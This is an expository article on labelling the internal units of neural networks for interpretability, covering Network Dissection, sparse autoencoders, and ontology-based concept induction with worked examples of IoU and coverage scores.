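# Naming the concepts inside neural networks: symbolic and neural labelling, and how transparent each is

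## What it means to name a concept inside a network

Neuron labelling means attaching words to the internal parts of a neural network to describe what each part detects. It belongs to interpretability, the branch of AI research that studies what a trained network has learned, not only what it outputs. The labels are usually short, such as "crosswalk" for a part of an image classifier that becomes active on pictures of pedestrian crossings, or "legal clauses" for a part of a language model that becomes active on contracts. Some researchers derive the labels by logic from explicitly written knowledge, others get them from a trained vision or language model, and some combine the two methods.

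A network turns an input, such as a photograph or a sentence, into an output through layers of arithmetic, and the intermediate results are all numbers. *Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026), Anthropic's account of research on its language model Claude, describes them as long lists that nobody can easily decode. A *unit* is any part of the network that gives one number per input, called its *activation*. This definition is deliberately loose, and *Evaluating Neuron Explanations* (Oikarinen, Yan and Weng, 2025) counts single neurons, weighted combinations of neurons and the channels of image networks as units. A channel is a small filter that slides across the picture, so strictly it gives one number per location. Researchers either keep these numbers separate or average them into a single value.

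People want labels for a network's units because nobody wrote down what the units do. Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026) point out in *Understanding AI from the Inside* that developers specify how a network learns but not what it learns. A list of labels would let an auditor look for a unit that responds to something it shouldn't. Anthropic has already tried using labelled internal features, among other tools, to assess the safety of its model Claude Opus 4.6.

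A *concept* here is a property that a person can recognise in an input. Barez and colleagues use the word more broadly, for any reusable piece of information in a network, including pieces that people have no name for and so cannot label.

### The shared steps

Labelling methods take their words from very different sources. Nearly all follow the same outline, though some merge two steps or leave out the last.

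1. Choose the units, usually a whole layer.
2. Run a *probing dataset* through the network and record each unit's activation on each input.
3. Separate the inputs that activate a unit from those that don't.
4. Propose a label that fits the activating inputs and not the others.
5. Score how well the concept's presence matches the unit's activity.
6. Test the label on new inputs.

Dalal, Rayan and colleagues (2024), in *On the Value of Labeled Data and Symbolic Methods*, carried out this process on a network that classifies scenes. They ran 1,370 images through the network and recorded the activations of the 64 neurons in a late layer. An image counted as activating a neuron if it produced at least 80% of that neuron's maximum activation, and as non-activating if it produced at most 20%. One neuron was labelled "cross_walk". The researchers then searched Google Images for that phrase, and 165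 of the 186 pictures they used activated the neuron, a *hit rate* of 88.7%. The neuron was also activated by 28.9% of the pictures they had fetched for other neurons' labels, which is its *off-target rate*. The hit rate means little without the off-target rate, because a neuron that is active on every image has a perfect hit rate for any label.

The non-activating inputs matter for a similar reason. *Contrastive Semantic Projection* (2026) gives the example of a unit that responds to spiderwebs. Spiders and webs tend to appear in the same pictures, so someone who looks only at the activating images may label the unit "spider". Pictures of a spider without a web would expose the mistake. New test inputs guard against a different error, since a label can fit incidental features of the images that suggested it. Oikarinen and colleagues therefore want the two datasets to have no inputs in common.

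### Network Dissection

The founding case is *Network Dissection* (Bau, Zhou and colleagues, 2017), a method from the Massachusetts Institute of Technology. Before it, people mostly looked at the images that activated a unit most and wrote down what they saw. *Network Dissection* automated that judgement by measuring how much image areas overlap.

They first assembled Broden, a collection of images in which people had marked objects, parts of objects and materials pixel by pixel. Textures and scenes carry a label for the whole image, and a program assigned each pixel one of eleven colour names. A black pixel on a cat's leg can therefore belong to "cat", "leg" and "black" at once. They ran these images through a network and, for each unit $k$, set a threshold that the unit exceeds at only 0.5% of all locations. Everything above the threshold forms the unit's mask $M_k(x)$ on image $x$, enlarged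 to match the resolution of the annotations. The human annotation for a concept $c$ is another mask, $L_c(x)$. The score is the *intersection over union*, or IoU:

$$\mathrm{IoU}_{k,c} = \frac{\sum_x |M_k(x) \cap L_c(x)|}{\sum_x |M_k(x) \cup L_c(x)|}$$

The numerator of the IoU counts the locations where the unit is active and the concept is present. The denominator counts the locations where either is true. Suppose a unit is active at 100 locations, crosswalks cover 80, and 60 locations are in both sets. The union is 100 + 80 − 60 = 120, and the IoU is 60/120 = 0.5. A broader label, such as "road", that covers all 100 active locations and 400 others would score only 100/500 = 0.2. A very narrow label that covers 20 of the active locations and nothing else would also score 20/100 = 0.2.

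Real units rarely come near 0.5. The examples on Bau and colleagues' project page run from about 0.09 to 0.29. They call a unit a detector for a concept once the IoU passes 0.04, and when several concepts pass, they label the unit with the highest-scoring one. In the crosswalk example, seven shared locations instead of sixty would have been enough to pass. The threshold is low, but chance overlap can be much lower. If a concept covered 0.5% of locations and had nothing to do with the unit, the expected score would be about 0.0025.

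IoU is useful because it penalises both labels that are too broad and labels that are too narrow. Oikarinen and colleagues illustrate this with pictures of a dog, a cat, another dog, a bear, a monkey and a flamingo. They imagine a unit that is active on the first three, for which the right label is "pet".

| Label | Share of active pictures that show the concept | Share of pictures showing the concept that are active (hit rate) | IoU |
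|---|---|---|---|
| dog | 0.67 | 1 | 0.67 |
| cat | 0.33 | 1 | 0.33 |
| pet | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| animal | 1 | 0.5 | 0.5 |

The first score doesn't distinguish "pet" from "animal", and the hit rate doesn't distinguish "pet" from "dog". Only IoU identifies the correct label. Of the 18 scores these researchers examined, IoU was one of five that passed both their checks for labels that are too broad or too narrow.

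A label can overlap well with a unit's activations and still describe the unit poorly, so Bau and colleagues also asked people to judge the labels. Paid raters looked at 15 images per unit, with the most active patches highlighted, and said whether a phrase described most of them. In the last convolutional layer of one network, they accepted 71% of the automatic labels and 91% of the labels that people had written. In the first layer, they accepted 37% and 82%, because Broden had too few colours and textures to describe what those early units respond to. The method and a person could also give different but reasonable labels, such as "crosswalk" and "horizontal lines" for the same unit. Where the two nearly always occur together, overlap alone can't show which name is better.

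The same researchers tested whether arbitrary mixtures of units can be labelled as readily as single units. They randomly rotated a layer of 256 units, which replaces each unit with a blend of all of them and loses no information. The number of distinct concepts with a matching unit dropped by 80%, so single units were a sensible thing to name, at least in that network.

Bau, Zhu and colleagues (2020), in *Understanding the Role of Individual Units in a Deep Neural Network*, later replaced the hand annotation of the probing images with a segmentation model, a network that marks which pixels belong to which object. The model supplied masks for 1,825 concepts. They found an "airplane" unit in a scene classifier whose training data had no airplane label. The unit's IoU was only 0.09, but a simple threshold on it told airplanes from other objects in ImageNet, a separate collection of object photographs,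 with 85.6% balanced accuracy (the average of its accuracy on the two groups), where guessing would give 50%. I therefore wouldn't assume that a low IoU means a bad label.

The same team then switched units off to see what the network used them for. Four of the 512 units in the last convolutional layer, which had matched snow, mountains, houses and trees, mattered most for recognising ski resorts. Without them, accuracy at telling ski resorts from other scenes fell from 81.4% to 64.0%, where chance is 50%. A label based on overlap describes what activates a unit, but showing how that activation affects the output requires an intervention like this one.

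### Units with several meanings

Network Dissection gives each unit one label, which works badly for a *polysemantic* unit, one that responds to several unrelated concepts. If a unit is active at 50 cat locations and 50 car locations, the label "cat" scores at most 50/100, even if those are all the cats in the dataset, and it leaves out the cars. The usual explanation is that a network has more concepts to represent than it has neurons, so it spreads each concept over several neurons, and each neuron helps represent several concepts. According to *Mechanistic Interpretability for Neural Networks* (2026), one layer can contain both single-concept and polysemantic neurons.

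There are two ways out. One is to allow a longer label, such as "cat OR car". The other is to choose different units, and for language models this has mostly meant the features of a *sparse autoencoder* (SAE). An SAE is a second network that researchers train to rebuild the first network's activations from a few active parts. If $x$ is the list of activations, the SAE approximates it as

$$\hat{x} = b + \sum_i f_i(x)\, W_i$$

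where each $W_i$ is a fixed direction in the space of activations, $f_i(x)$ is the strength of feature $i$ on this input, and $b$ is a constant. Training minimises the squared error between $x$ and $\hat{x}$ plus a penalty on the total strength of the features, which pushes most of them to zero. Templeton, Conerly and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling Monosemanticity*, trained SAEs with up to 34 million features on Claude 3 Sonnet, a commercial language model. On average fewer than 300 features were active on any one token (a word or piece of a word). One of them was active on mentions of the Golden Gate Bridge, and on photographs of it too, though the SAE had trained only on text.

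The features have no names, so they still have to be labelled, and there are now millions of units to label instead of hundreds. They also don't capture all of the network's activity. The SAEs of Templeton and colleagues accounted for at least 65% of the variance in the activations, and anything in the remainder has no feature to label.

### Where background knowledge enters

A method cannot name a concept from activations alone. Everything else it uses is its *background knowledge*, which enters at more points than one might expect.

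A person or a model has to supply the annotations, for example by marking where the crosswalks are. Bau and colleagues concede that their method is only as good as its dataset, Broden. A unit that matches a recognisable concept scores badly if Broden doesn't contain that concept. This limitation comes partly from the *concept vocabulary*, the set of concepts from which the labels may come. In *LINE*, Zaigrajew, Piechota and colleagues (2026) describe a unit that was labelled "pool table" from a fixed list. In their own method, a language model keeps proposing new labels, and with it they found that the unit responded more strongly to "weightlifting".

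Relations among concepts are easier to overlook. Even Broden has a few built in, since its makers merged synonyms and excluded 29 terms they thought too general, such as "machine" for "car". Dalal and colleagues used far more, taken from a hierarchy of about two million classes derived from Wikipedia. Background knowledge can also consist of measurements, such as those drawn from quantitative descriptions of image patches in *Understanding Contextual Bias in Agricultural CNNs Through Hidden-Neuron Concept Induction* (2026).

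Finally, the source of the test inputs can affect the result. In the crosswalk test, the pictures that failed to activate the neuron were mostly computer-generated, while the probing images were photographs. Some of the missing 11% may therefore reflect what Google Images returns for "cross_walk" rather than a fault in the label.

### What "transparent" can mean

Researchers on all sides say they want transparent labelling, but they don't always mean the same thing by it. "Transparent" can mean that a person can follow the *procedure* that leads from activations to label. It can also mean that a person can inspect the *knowledge* the procedure used, for instance by looking at an annotated image. Or it can mean that a person can check the *label* against new inputs, however it was produced.

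The original Network Dissection does reasonably well on each count. Its procedure is thresholding and counting, its annotations can be inspected, and raters can judge its labels. The 2020 version keeps the counting and the checks, but part of its knowledge is now in the weights of a segmentation model, where nobody can read it directly. When a language model writes the labels, neither its reasoning nor its knowledge can be inspected this way, but anyone can still test a label such as "crosswalk" by collecting pictures of crosswalks and seeing whether the neuron activates. The check itself can become opaque when researchers have a second language model predict a unit's activations from its label. Feldhus and Kopf (2025), in *Interpreting Language Models Through Concept Descriptions*, caution that a high score for these predictions may reflect the predicting model's skill and not the quality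 of the label.

Dalal and colleagues' objection that a language model which explains a network is "yet another black box" is about the labelling procedure. Zaigrajew and colleagues call their language-model method "highly transparent" because it records every label it tried, with the model's stated reasons and the test images. It is disputed whether a procedure that isn't a black box, or one that keeps such a record, makes the final label easier to understand.

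### Three positions

Proponents of symbolic labelling hold that an explanation should not itself need explaining. Dalal and colleagues set four requirements: nobody should hand-pick the concepts, the method that extracts them should itself be explainable, end users should understand the concepts without knowing deep learning, and the pool of concepts should contain meaningful relations that the method uses. To meet these requirements, they use concept induction, which derives a logical description of the activating inputs from an *ontology*, a formal list of classes and the relations among them. Other symbolic methods search for formulas over annotated data. La Rosa and Gilpin (2026), in *Guaranteed Optimal Compositional Explanations for Neurons*, give "((Cat OR Car) AND White)" as an example of such a label.

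Those who favour neural labelling see annotation as the problem. Oikarinen and Weng (2022) argue in *CLIP-Dissect* that dense annotation is expensive and that adding a concept means annotating images again. Their method uses a model trained on pairs of images and text, so the probing images need no labels and any list of words can serve as the vocabulary. Researchers can replace that model with a better one. For language models, the labeller is usually another language model, which reads passages that activate a unit and writes a phrase in its own words. In *Building Auditable AI Text Detectors with Sparse Autoencoders* (2026), one such labeller is instructed to write explanations that are specific, but not so specific that they exclude most of the examples.

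The combined position keeps the logical form of the label but uses a neural model to supply knowledge that people would otherwise have to write down. For instance, a segmentation model marks where the cats and cars are, and a search over explicit formulas then finds the label. La Rosa and Gilpin's definitions allow this, since the annotations may come with the dataset or from an external model. The approach is attractive because it produces labels whose parts and connectives anyone can read, without anyone having to annotate the images by hand.

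## Deriving labels from an ontology by logic

Most of the work on concept induction for neurons comes from Pascal Hitzler's group at Kansas State University. The group first objects to testing a network for a short list of concepts that a researcher has picked. This approach assumes that the network uses the categories people find convenient, which Dalal and colleagues call an "as-yet unfounded conjecture". It also invites confirmation bias, because a researcher who expects to find crosswalks will put crosswalks on the list.

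A longer list only partly helps. Dalal and colleagues object that a list of common English words is too coarse for gene studies or medical diagnosis, and that it records no relations among its words. A program cannot learn from such a list that every skyscraper is a building. An ontology contains statements of this kind, and a method that reasons over them can offer labels at several levels of generality.

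They also want a procedure that a person can check step by step, which is possible with deduction but not with a language model. However, Dalal, Rayan and colleagues (2026), in *Toward a Neurosymbolic Understanding of Hidden Neuron Activations*, report that people found GPT-4's concepts easier to understand than those derived by logic.

### Description logic

Description logic is a family of formal languages for describing kinds of things and how they relate. It is the basis of OWL, the Web Ontology Language, which researchers developed to make knowledge on the web usable by machines. A knowledge base in such a language has a *TBox*, which contains general statements about classes, and an *ABox*, which contains facts about individuals.

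Take a TBox with three statements, where ⊑ means "is a kind of":

$$\text{Crosswalk} \sqsubseteq \text{RoadFeature} \qquad \text{Manhole} \sqsubseteq \text{RoadFeature} \qquad \text{Bed} \sqsubseteq \text{Furniture}$$

The ABox describes four photographs.

| Photograph | Recorded contents |
|---|---|
| a | a crosswalk |
| b | a crosswalk and a car |
| c | a manhole |
| d | a bed |

In full notation the first row consists of two facts, contains(a, o) and Crosswalk(o), where o is the particular crosswalk in the picture.

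Class names combine into larger expressions. $A \sqcap B$ covers everything that is both A and B, $A \sqcup B$ covers everything that is A, B or both, and $\neg A$ covers everything that is not A. The expression $\exists \text{contains}.\text{Crosswalk}$ covers everything that contains at least one crosswalk, and $\forall \text{contains}.\text{Furniture}$ covers everything that contains only furniture.

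If $K$ is the knowledge base, $K \models E(x)$ means that $x$ must belong to $E$ whenever everything in $K$ is true. Here $K$ entails that photograph a contains a road feature. This fact is not recorded in $K$, but it follows from the crosswalk in the ABox and the first statement in the TBox. A reasoner is a program that works out such consequences.

$K$ does not entail that photograph a contains a car. It also doesn't entail that there is no car, since the annotator may have missed one. Ontologies standardly use this *open-world reading*, in which whatever $K$ leaves out is unknown. Ordinary databases usually use a *closed-world reading*, in which a car that nobody recorded isn't there. So $K \not\models E(x)$ means only that $E(x)$ can't be proved from $K$, not that it is false.

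Concept induction runs the reasoning backwards. Given a set $P$ of positive examples, a set $N$ of negative examples and a knowledge base $K$, the task is to find a class expression $E$ such that

$$K \models E(p) \text{ for every } p \in P \qquad \text{and} \qquad K \not\models E(q) \text{ for every } q \in N$$

Suppose photographs a and b activate a neuron while c and d don't. Then $\exists \text{contains}.\text{Crosswalk}$ is a solution, and $\exists \text{contains}.\text{RoadFeature}$ is not, because it is also true of c. If c activates the neuron too, $\exists \text{contains}.\text{RoadFeature}$ becomes a solution, because it covers all three positives and excludes d, the photograph of a bed. $\exists \text{contains}.\text{Crosswalk}$ is no longer one, because it misses c. The label "road feature" comes from the ontology's hierarchy, since no annotator applied it to a picture. "Contains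 a crosswalk or a manhole" would fit just as well, so a learner also needs a rule for choosing among solutions, usually a preference for the shorter one. With real data there is often no perfect solution, and the learner returns the best approximations it found, each with a score.

### DL-Learner and ECII

DL-Learner is the established system for this task. It uses a *refinement operator*, an idea from inductive logic programming, to turn one candidate expression into a set of new ones. It then scores each new expression on the examples, keeps the best and refines those in turn. The method has formal correctness results, but every score requires calls to a reasoner, and reasoning over a large ontology is slow.

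Hitzler's group ran into this limit when they first tried to explain neural networks with it. *Efficient Concept Induction for Description Logics* (Sarker and Hitzler, 2018) reports that a single run could easily take over two hours, and that the application needed thousands of runs. A thousand two-hour runs, one after another, would take almost twelve weeks. Most of that reasoning is repeated, because the ontology stays the same from neuron to neuron and only the examples change.

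Their replacement is ECII, short for Efficient Concept Induction from Instances and pronounced "easy". It calls the reasoner once per run:

1. Build a finite stock of compound classes and give each one a name. By default these contain at most three ANDs and three "contains some" conditions.
2. Run the reasoner once to find which individuals belong to which classes, and store the result.
3. Assemble candidate expressions from the stored classes with AND, OR and NOT, and score them by comparing sets.

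In the third step, ECII forms clauses such as "a vehicle that is neither a bus nor a truck", each with at most three classes. It ranks the clauses by how many examples they sort correctly, keeps the best 50 and joins up to three of them with OR. When two candidates tie, ECII picks the shorter one. Sarker and Hitzler chose this form because they thought people would find it easy to read.

ECII was up to several orders of magnitude faster than DL-Learner on large ontologies, but it can't find a solution that needs a compound class missing from the stock. It also compares sets without full deduction. For example, it counts every object without a recorded "car" class as "not a car", which is a closed-world shortcut. Sarker and Hitzler say they accept some reasoning mistakes in exchange for speed.

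DL-Learner doesn't scale to an ontology of two million classes, so Dalal and colleagues had little choice but to use another method. Their knowledge base contains only a class hierarchy and a list of the objects in each image, so the deduction consists of following "is a kind of" links upwards, and the rest of the procedure is counting. That makes the method easy to check, as they claim, but it leaves most of the expressive power of description logic unused.

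### Neuron 1 from start to finish

For their experiment, Dalal and colleagues fine-tuned ResNet50V2, an image classifier, on photographs from ADE20K, a large collection of annotated scenes. The network sorts pictures into ten kinds of scene, including bathrooms, highways and streets, and reached 86% accuracy on validation images. They analysed its last hidden layer because late layers tend to respond to things like roads and faces, which an ontology of objects has names for, while early layers respond to lines and colours.

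For neuron 1, the activating images (at least 80% of the maximum activation) formed $P$ and the non-activating ones (at most 20%) formed $N$. Dalal and colleagues left out the images in between and describe the cut-offs as a best guess, meant to keep the two sets clearly apart.

Dalal and colleagues next linked the images to the ontology. People had already outlined and named the objects in every ADE20K picture, and the network never saw these annotations. The researchers used only the object names, not the outlines or the scene category. They matched each name to a class in the Wikipedia-derived hierarchy if the two strings were identical, so a picture with "door" among its objects was linked to the class "door".

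ECII then returned a ranked list of expressions. The first two were both "cross_walk", and the third was "bushes, bush", where the comma means AND.

At this stage "cross_walk" is only a hypothesis. A Google Images search for the term produced 233 pictures, which the researchers divided into 186 for a first test and 47 for a second. In the first test they call a label *confirmed* if at least 80% of its pictures activate the neuron, and "cross_walk" passes with a hit rate of 88.7%. The researchers don't use the off-target rate, here 28.9%, in this decision, so a label could pass however high that rate was.

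The second test does compare the two groups. Of the 47 remaining crosswalk pictures, 43 (91.5%) activated the neuron, against 28.9% of the pictures held back for other labels. The mean activations were 4.17 and 0.67. To check whether the difference was due to chance, Dalal and colleagues used the Mann–Whitney U test, which ranks all the pictures by activation and tests whether one group tends to rank higher. It doesn't require the activations to follow a bell curve, and these don't, since more than half of the off-target values are zero. The result was $z = -8.92$, with $p < 0.00001$.

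These rates depend heavily on the threshold for counting a neuron as activated. One caption in Dalal and colleagues' 2026 paper gives the threshold as 80% of the maximum activation, but the figures don't fit that. In a later analysis, the off-target rate for "cross_walk" is 28.2% with a threshold of zero, 6.8% with a threshold of 20% of the maximum, and 1.5% with one of 40%. The published hit rate of 88.7% therefore includes pictures that barely activated the neuron. A higher threshold would lower the hit rate too, but probably by much less, because the two means are so far apart.

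The ranking also gives a hint about what else the neuron responds to. About 48% of the pictures Google returned for "bushes, bush" activated it, and several of the off-target pictures that activated it show plants or parts of a road. "Cross_walk" is a good label for neuron 1, but the neuron may respond to streets more generally.

### What the coverage score measures

ECII ranked "cross_walk" first because of its *coverage*:

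$$\text{coverage}(E) = \frac{|\{p \in P : K \models E(p)\}| + |\{n \in N : K \not\models E(n)\}|}{|P \cup N|}$$

The numerator counts the positives that the expression includes and the negatives that it leaves out, so coverage is accuracy, the share of examples classified correctly. Accuracy is a poor measure when one group is much larger than the other. Here the negatives usually far outnumber the positives, because few images come within 20% of a neuron's maximum activation.

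Suppose there are 10 positives and 990 negatives. An expression that is true of nothing gets all the positives wrong and all the negatives right, so it scores 990/1000. The table compares it with two other expressions and gives the IoU of all three, treating the positives as the active inputs.

| Expression | Coverage | IoU |
|---|---|---|
| true of no image | 0.990 | 0 |
| true of one positive and no negatives | 0.991 | 0.10 |
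| true of all 10 positives and 20 negatives | 0.980 | 0.33 |

Only the last expression is very informative about the neuron, and it has the lowest coverage. Its balanced accuracy would be 0.99, while that of the empty expression would be 0.5.

For example, neuron 60 of the same network was labelled "paper_towels, jar", with a coverage of 0.999, higher than the 0.994 for "cross_walk". Dalal and colleagues found 87 pictures for the label, none of which activated the neuron. Only 1.2% of the other pictures did, so perhaps no label would have done well. ECII worked with at most 1,370 images, so a coverage of 0.999 means that it sorted all but one or two correctly. That would be impressive if dozens of images had strongly activated the neuron, but if only two or three had, any pair of objects that happened to appear only in those images would score as well.

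A label can have perfect coverage and still fail. In *Evaluation of Concept Induction in Explainable AI Using Multiple Datasets*, Akkamahadevi, Dalal and Hitzler report a neuron with the label "Mousepad and Speaker" whose coverage was 1.000 and whose hit rate was 0%. Class imbalance can hide a label's errors, but it can't be the whole explanation here, because this label had none to three decimal places. More likely, the label fitted a chance pattern in the probing images.

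These do not seem to be isolated cases. ECII produced labels for 50 neurons in the original network. Average coverage was about 0.9925 both for the 20 labels that passed the first image test and for the 30 that failed. Of the twelve labels with coverage of 0.999 or more, four passed. Within this range, coverage was of almost no use in predicting which labels would pass.

The test on new images catches most of the errors, but it can only reject a bad label, even when a better one is further down the list. When Dalal and colleagues later looked at the top three labels for each neuron, they found such cases. Neuron 50's first label, "night_table", failed with a hit rate of 65.6%, while "pillow", lower in the ranking, had a hit rate of 99.4%. For neuron 62, "sideboard" reached 21.0% and "buffet" 83.6%, although a search for "buffet" may return tables of food as well as furniture.

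### The other neurons

Of the 64 neurons, 14 were not active on any probing image. Among the 50 that received labels, 20 passed the first test and 19 of those also passed the second. The exception was "building" for neuron 0, which was active on 81% of the held-out building pictures and 73% of the others.

A neuron can pass without being selective. Neuron 43, labelled "central_reservation" (the strip that divides a highway), was active on 95.5% of the pictures for its label and 85.0% of the pictures for other labels. It still passed the second test easily, because its mean activation was about twice as high on pictures of central reservations. The Mann–Whitney test shows that a neuron responds more strongly to the labelled concept, but it can't show whether the neuron also responds to many other things, as many of these neurons do.

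Some of the off-target activity is correct. For the label "road", the off-target pictures include those that Google returned for "cross_walk" and for "road, car", nearly all of which presumably show roads. The 74% off-target rate for that neuron therefore overstates its errors.

Selectivity may also be low because the network spreads a concept over several neurons, a possibility Dalal and colleagues expected from the start. They checked this by looking at neurons with related labels together. Neuron 3 was active on 98% of pillow pictures and 61% of other pictures, and neuron 50 on 99% and 67%. Both were active on 97.6% of the pillow pictures but only 46.5% of the others. When each had to exceed 20% of its maximum, the rate on other pictures fell to 9.6%. Two unselective neurons can apparently form a fairly selective detector together. The researchers tried only groups with related labels,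 because 64 neurons can form $2^{64}$ groups.

### Other networks and scenes

A method that worked on one network might not work on others. Akkamahadevi and colleagues automated the procedure and repeated it on five selections of ADE20K scenes, starting with the original one, and trained a new network for each. The numbers of neurons whose labels passed both tests were 15, 17, 15, 19 and 7. The last figure came from a network that had to distinguish 50 kinds of scene, where only eight labels passed the first test.

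Retraining on the original ten scenes changed some labels. Neuron 22, for example, went from "skyscraper" to "Bus and Autobus". Akkamahadevi and colleagues take this to mean that the method is sensitive to small differences in training. The change may be less worrying than that, because training starts from random weights and there is no reason to expect neuron 22 to have the same role in both networks. A better test of stability would keep the network fixed and change the probing images.

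The totals don't show that ten of the 17 validated neurons in the second selection have the same label, "Mountain". One of the ten scenes that the network had to recognise was snowy mountains, and the layer under study is the last one before the output, so it isn't surprising that many of its neurons follow the output categories. Even if such a label is correct, an auditor may learn little from it about how the network reached its answer. "Cross_walk" is more informative, because no output category has that name.

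In *A Case Study on Concept Induction for Neuron-Level Interpretability in CNN*, Sen Sarma, Akkamahadevi and Hitzler (2026) switched the photographs to SUN2012, another annotated collection of scenes, and the network to InceptionV3, which reached 92.7% validation accuracy on the dataset's ten largest categories. They kept the 80% and 20% cut-offs, ECII and the Wikipedia hierarchy. Of the 64 neurons, 32 passed the first test, and 29 of those also passed the second.

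They compare their 32 with the 19 of the original study, but 19 was the number of *different* labels there. Counted the same way, SUN2012 gives 24, which is still an improvement, because six neurons share the label "snowy_mountain" and a few other labels repeat. A crosswalk neuron appeared again, with a hit rate of 81.3% and an off-target rate of 23.4%, which is good evidence that the first one wasn't a chance result.

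One of the confirmed labels is "brocoli, cheese" (the spelling is the ontology's), with a hit rate of 93.8% and an off-target rate of 39.0%. None of the ten scenes is a kind of food. The neuron may well respond to something that often accompanies food, such as plates or a kitchen counter, and a test with pictures of broccoli and cheese can't distinguish that from a response to the food itself.

### Text and sound

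Photographs suit the method because people have already listed the objects in them. For text and sound, researchers have to find another source of symbols.

Das, Dalal and Hitzler (2025), in *Hidden Neuron Activation Analysis on Labeled Text Data*, studied a recurrent network that sorts news items into world, sports, business and technology with 90% accuracy. For each of 64 neurons, they again divided the inputs into positive and negative texts at 80% and 20% of the neuron's maximum activation. They took the words with the highest TF-IDF weight from the positive texts and removed those also prevalent in the negative texts. TF-IDF is high for words that are frequent in a text but rare in the collection. They then mapped each remaining word to its most common noun sense in WordNet, a lexical database of English. The resulting labels are lists such as "software, code, internet".

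This method follows the outline of concept induction but leaves out its core step, in which a learner searches for a logical expression. For each neuron, GPT-4 wrote 20 test sentences with the concepts and 20 without them. Of the 53 neurons that Das and colleagues could evaluate, 31 passed a first test with half of the sentences, 25 reached the 80% hit rate again with the other half, and 23 of the 25 also showed a significant difference. The labels closely follow the four news categories, and seven of the 25 list Iraq, Baghdad and the Gaza Strip in some order.

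Das and Hitzler (2026) use concept induction proper in *Bridging Neural Representations and Symbolic Semantics in Audio Classification*. They trained one network to recognise five music genres and another to recognise five instruments, both from 57 measurements of three-second clips. To obtain symbols, they turned some of the measurements into words. They labelled a clip "Soft" if its average energy was in the lowest quarter, "Loud" if it was in the highest quarter, and neither if it was in the middle half. They used similar pairs of words for brightness, tempo and other properties.

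The ontology here has no hierarchy and is small enough for DL-Learner, which Das and Hitzler ran with a closed-world reading. DL-Learner's labels make more use of logic than ECII's did on photographs. One genre neuron is labelled "Bright and not Rich", and another "Crisp and ((Loud and Slow) or (not Rich))". The words name ranges of the same numbers that the network receives as input, so they are closer to the network's data than "crosswalk" is to pixels. Das and Hitzler acknowledge that the words only roughly describe what a listener would hear.

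For the genre network, 9 of 32 neurons passed the first test and 7 passed the second. For instruments, 10 passed the first and 9 passed the second. Das and Hitzler compare these results with the earlier ones and find the shares of validated neurons comparable, at 22% to 45%, although the tests were rather different.

| Data | Test inputs per label, first test | "Active" means | Hit rate needed | Passed first test | Passed all tests |
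|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ADE20K scenes | 80–212 pictures | above zero | 80% | 20 of 64 | 19 |
| SUN2012 scenes | up to 80 pictures | above zero | 80% | 32 of 64 | 29 |
| News texts | 10 sentences | above 80% of maximum | 80% | 31 of 64 | 23 |
| Music genres | 10 clips | at least 60% of maximum | 50% | 9 of 32 | 7 |
| Instruments | 10 clips | at least 60% of maximum | 50% | 10 of 32 | 9 |

The audio study required a hit rate of only 50%, but each hit needed a strong activation, whereas almost any activation sufficed for photographs. With only ten clips, a single clip can also decide whether a label passes. The results support the claim that the approach carries over to other kinds of data, but not a ranking of the domains.

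### Textures and edges

The work described so far concerns the last hidden layer and, for images, whole objects. *Understanding Contextual Bias in Agricultural CNNs Through Hidden-Neuron Concept Induction*, from November 2026, goes deeper into the network and does not use object names. It follows up a finding that some image classifiers for crops and weeds do far better than chance on a patch of 20 by 20 pixels from the corner of a photograph, where often none of the plant is visible. On one two-class dataset, accuracy on such patches averaged 91%. The researchers wanted to know what the hidden neurons respond to in these patches.

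Annotators could not list the objects in a patch of soil, so the researchers used a program to compute 338 measurements of each patch. These fall into 13 families that describe properties such as texture, edges and the distribution of brightness. The researchers divided the range of each measurement into intervals and made each interval a class in an OWL ontology. A label then means, for instance, that a certain texture measurement lies between 0.105 and 0.150. DL-Learner spent up to 60 seconds per run searching for expressions.

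The design covered five datasets, five patch positions, four network architectures and three depths. The researchers took up to 50 neurons from each layer and tried each one with several families of measurements, for a total of 105,000 cases. DL-Learner returned an expression in 77,027 of them. For one family, which describes shapes, every expression was "Thing", the class that contains everything. After the researchers removed such empty labels and others they couldn't test, 48,013 neuron-family pairs remained.

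They tested these 48,013 pairs of neurons and labels on images they had not used to find the labels. To pass, a pair needed $p < 0.05$ on the Mann–Whitney test and a Cliff's delta of at least 0.33. Cliff's delta is the probability that a random image matching the label activates the neuron more than a random image that doesn't match, minus the probability of the opposite. The second condition is useful because this many tests at the 5% level could produce about 2,400 significant results by chance. 13,164 pairs passed, which is 27.4% of those tested and 12.5% of the original cases.

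The pass rate, averaged over the combinations of dataset and patch position, was 40.2% at middle layers, 26.9% at somewhat deeper layers and 12.0% at the deepest. This fits the usual view that middle layers respond to textures and late layers to objects. However, the researchers note a flaw in the comparison. They had asked a language model, Claude Sonnet, which families were worth testing at which depth. The two most successful families, edges and a kind of directional texture filter, were tested only at middle layers and raised the average there.

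It is fairer to compare only the families that the researchers tested at all three depths. The pass rate for one set of texture measurements fell from 55.2% to 46.6% and then 33.6%, while the rate for another family fell from 54.4% to 33.8% and then 18.0%. The decline is real, but for some properties it is much gentler than the overall averages suggest.

The number of validated labels did not correspond to how much a network relied on background. The pass rate was lowest for cassava leaves (19.2%), where the classifiers depended heavily on background, and highest for sugarcane (40.5%), where they depended on it only moderately. The researchers have not yet intervened, for example by removing a texture from the images, to test whether the network's decisions depend on it.

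## Searching for logical formulas and rules that match a unit

Unlike concept induction, a second group of symbolic methods doesn't need an ontology. Researchers combine annotated concepts into logical formulas and search for the formula that best matches a unit's activity. The drawback is that the search can return "crosswalk OR manhole" but not "road feature", unless someone has annotated road features too.

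### Compositional explanations

Network Dissection compares a unit's mask with one concept at a time. *Compositional Explanations of Neurons* (Mu and Andreas, 2020) extends it by first combining concept masks with logical operators. For example, "water AND NOT blue" covers water of any colour except blue. The combination is also a mask, so its IoU with the unit's mask is calculated as before.

To find a good formula they use *beam search*, which keeps only the most promising candidates at each step:

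1. Score every single concept and keep the best ten.
2. Extend each of the ten with every other concept, using each connective, and keep the ten best results.
3. Repeat step 2 until the formulas reach the maximum length.

The arithmetic is easy to follow in a small invented example. Suppose a unit responds to white tables and to sinks of any colour, and the images contain these locations:

| Kind of location | Number | Unit active? |
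|---|---|---|
| white table | 40 | yes |
| table of another colour | 20 | no |
| white sink | 20 | yes |
| sink of another colour | 10 | yes |
| anything else white | 100 | no |

The unit is active at 70 locations, and the formulas score as follows:

| Formula | Shared locations | Union | IoU |
|---|---|---|---|
| table | 40 | 90 | 0.44 |
| sink | 30 | 70 | 0.43 |
| white | 60 | 170 | 0.35 |
| table OR sink | 70 | 90 | 0.78 |
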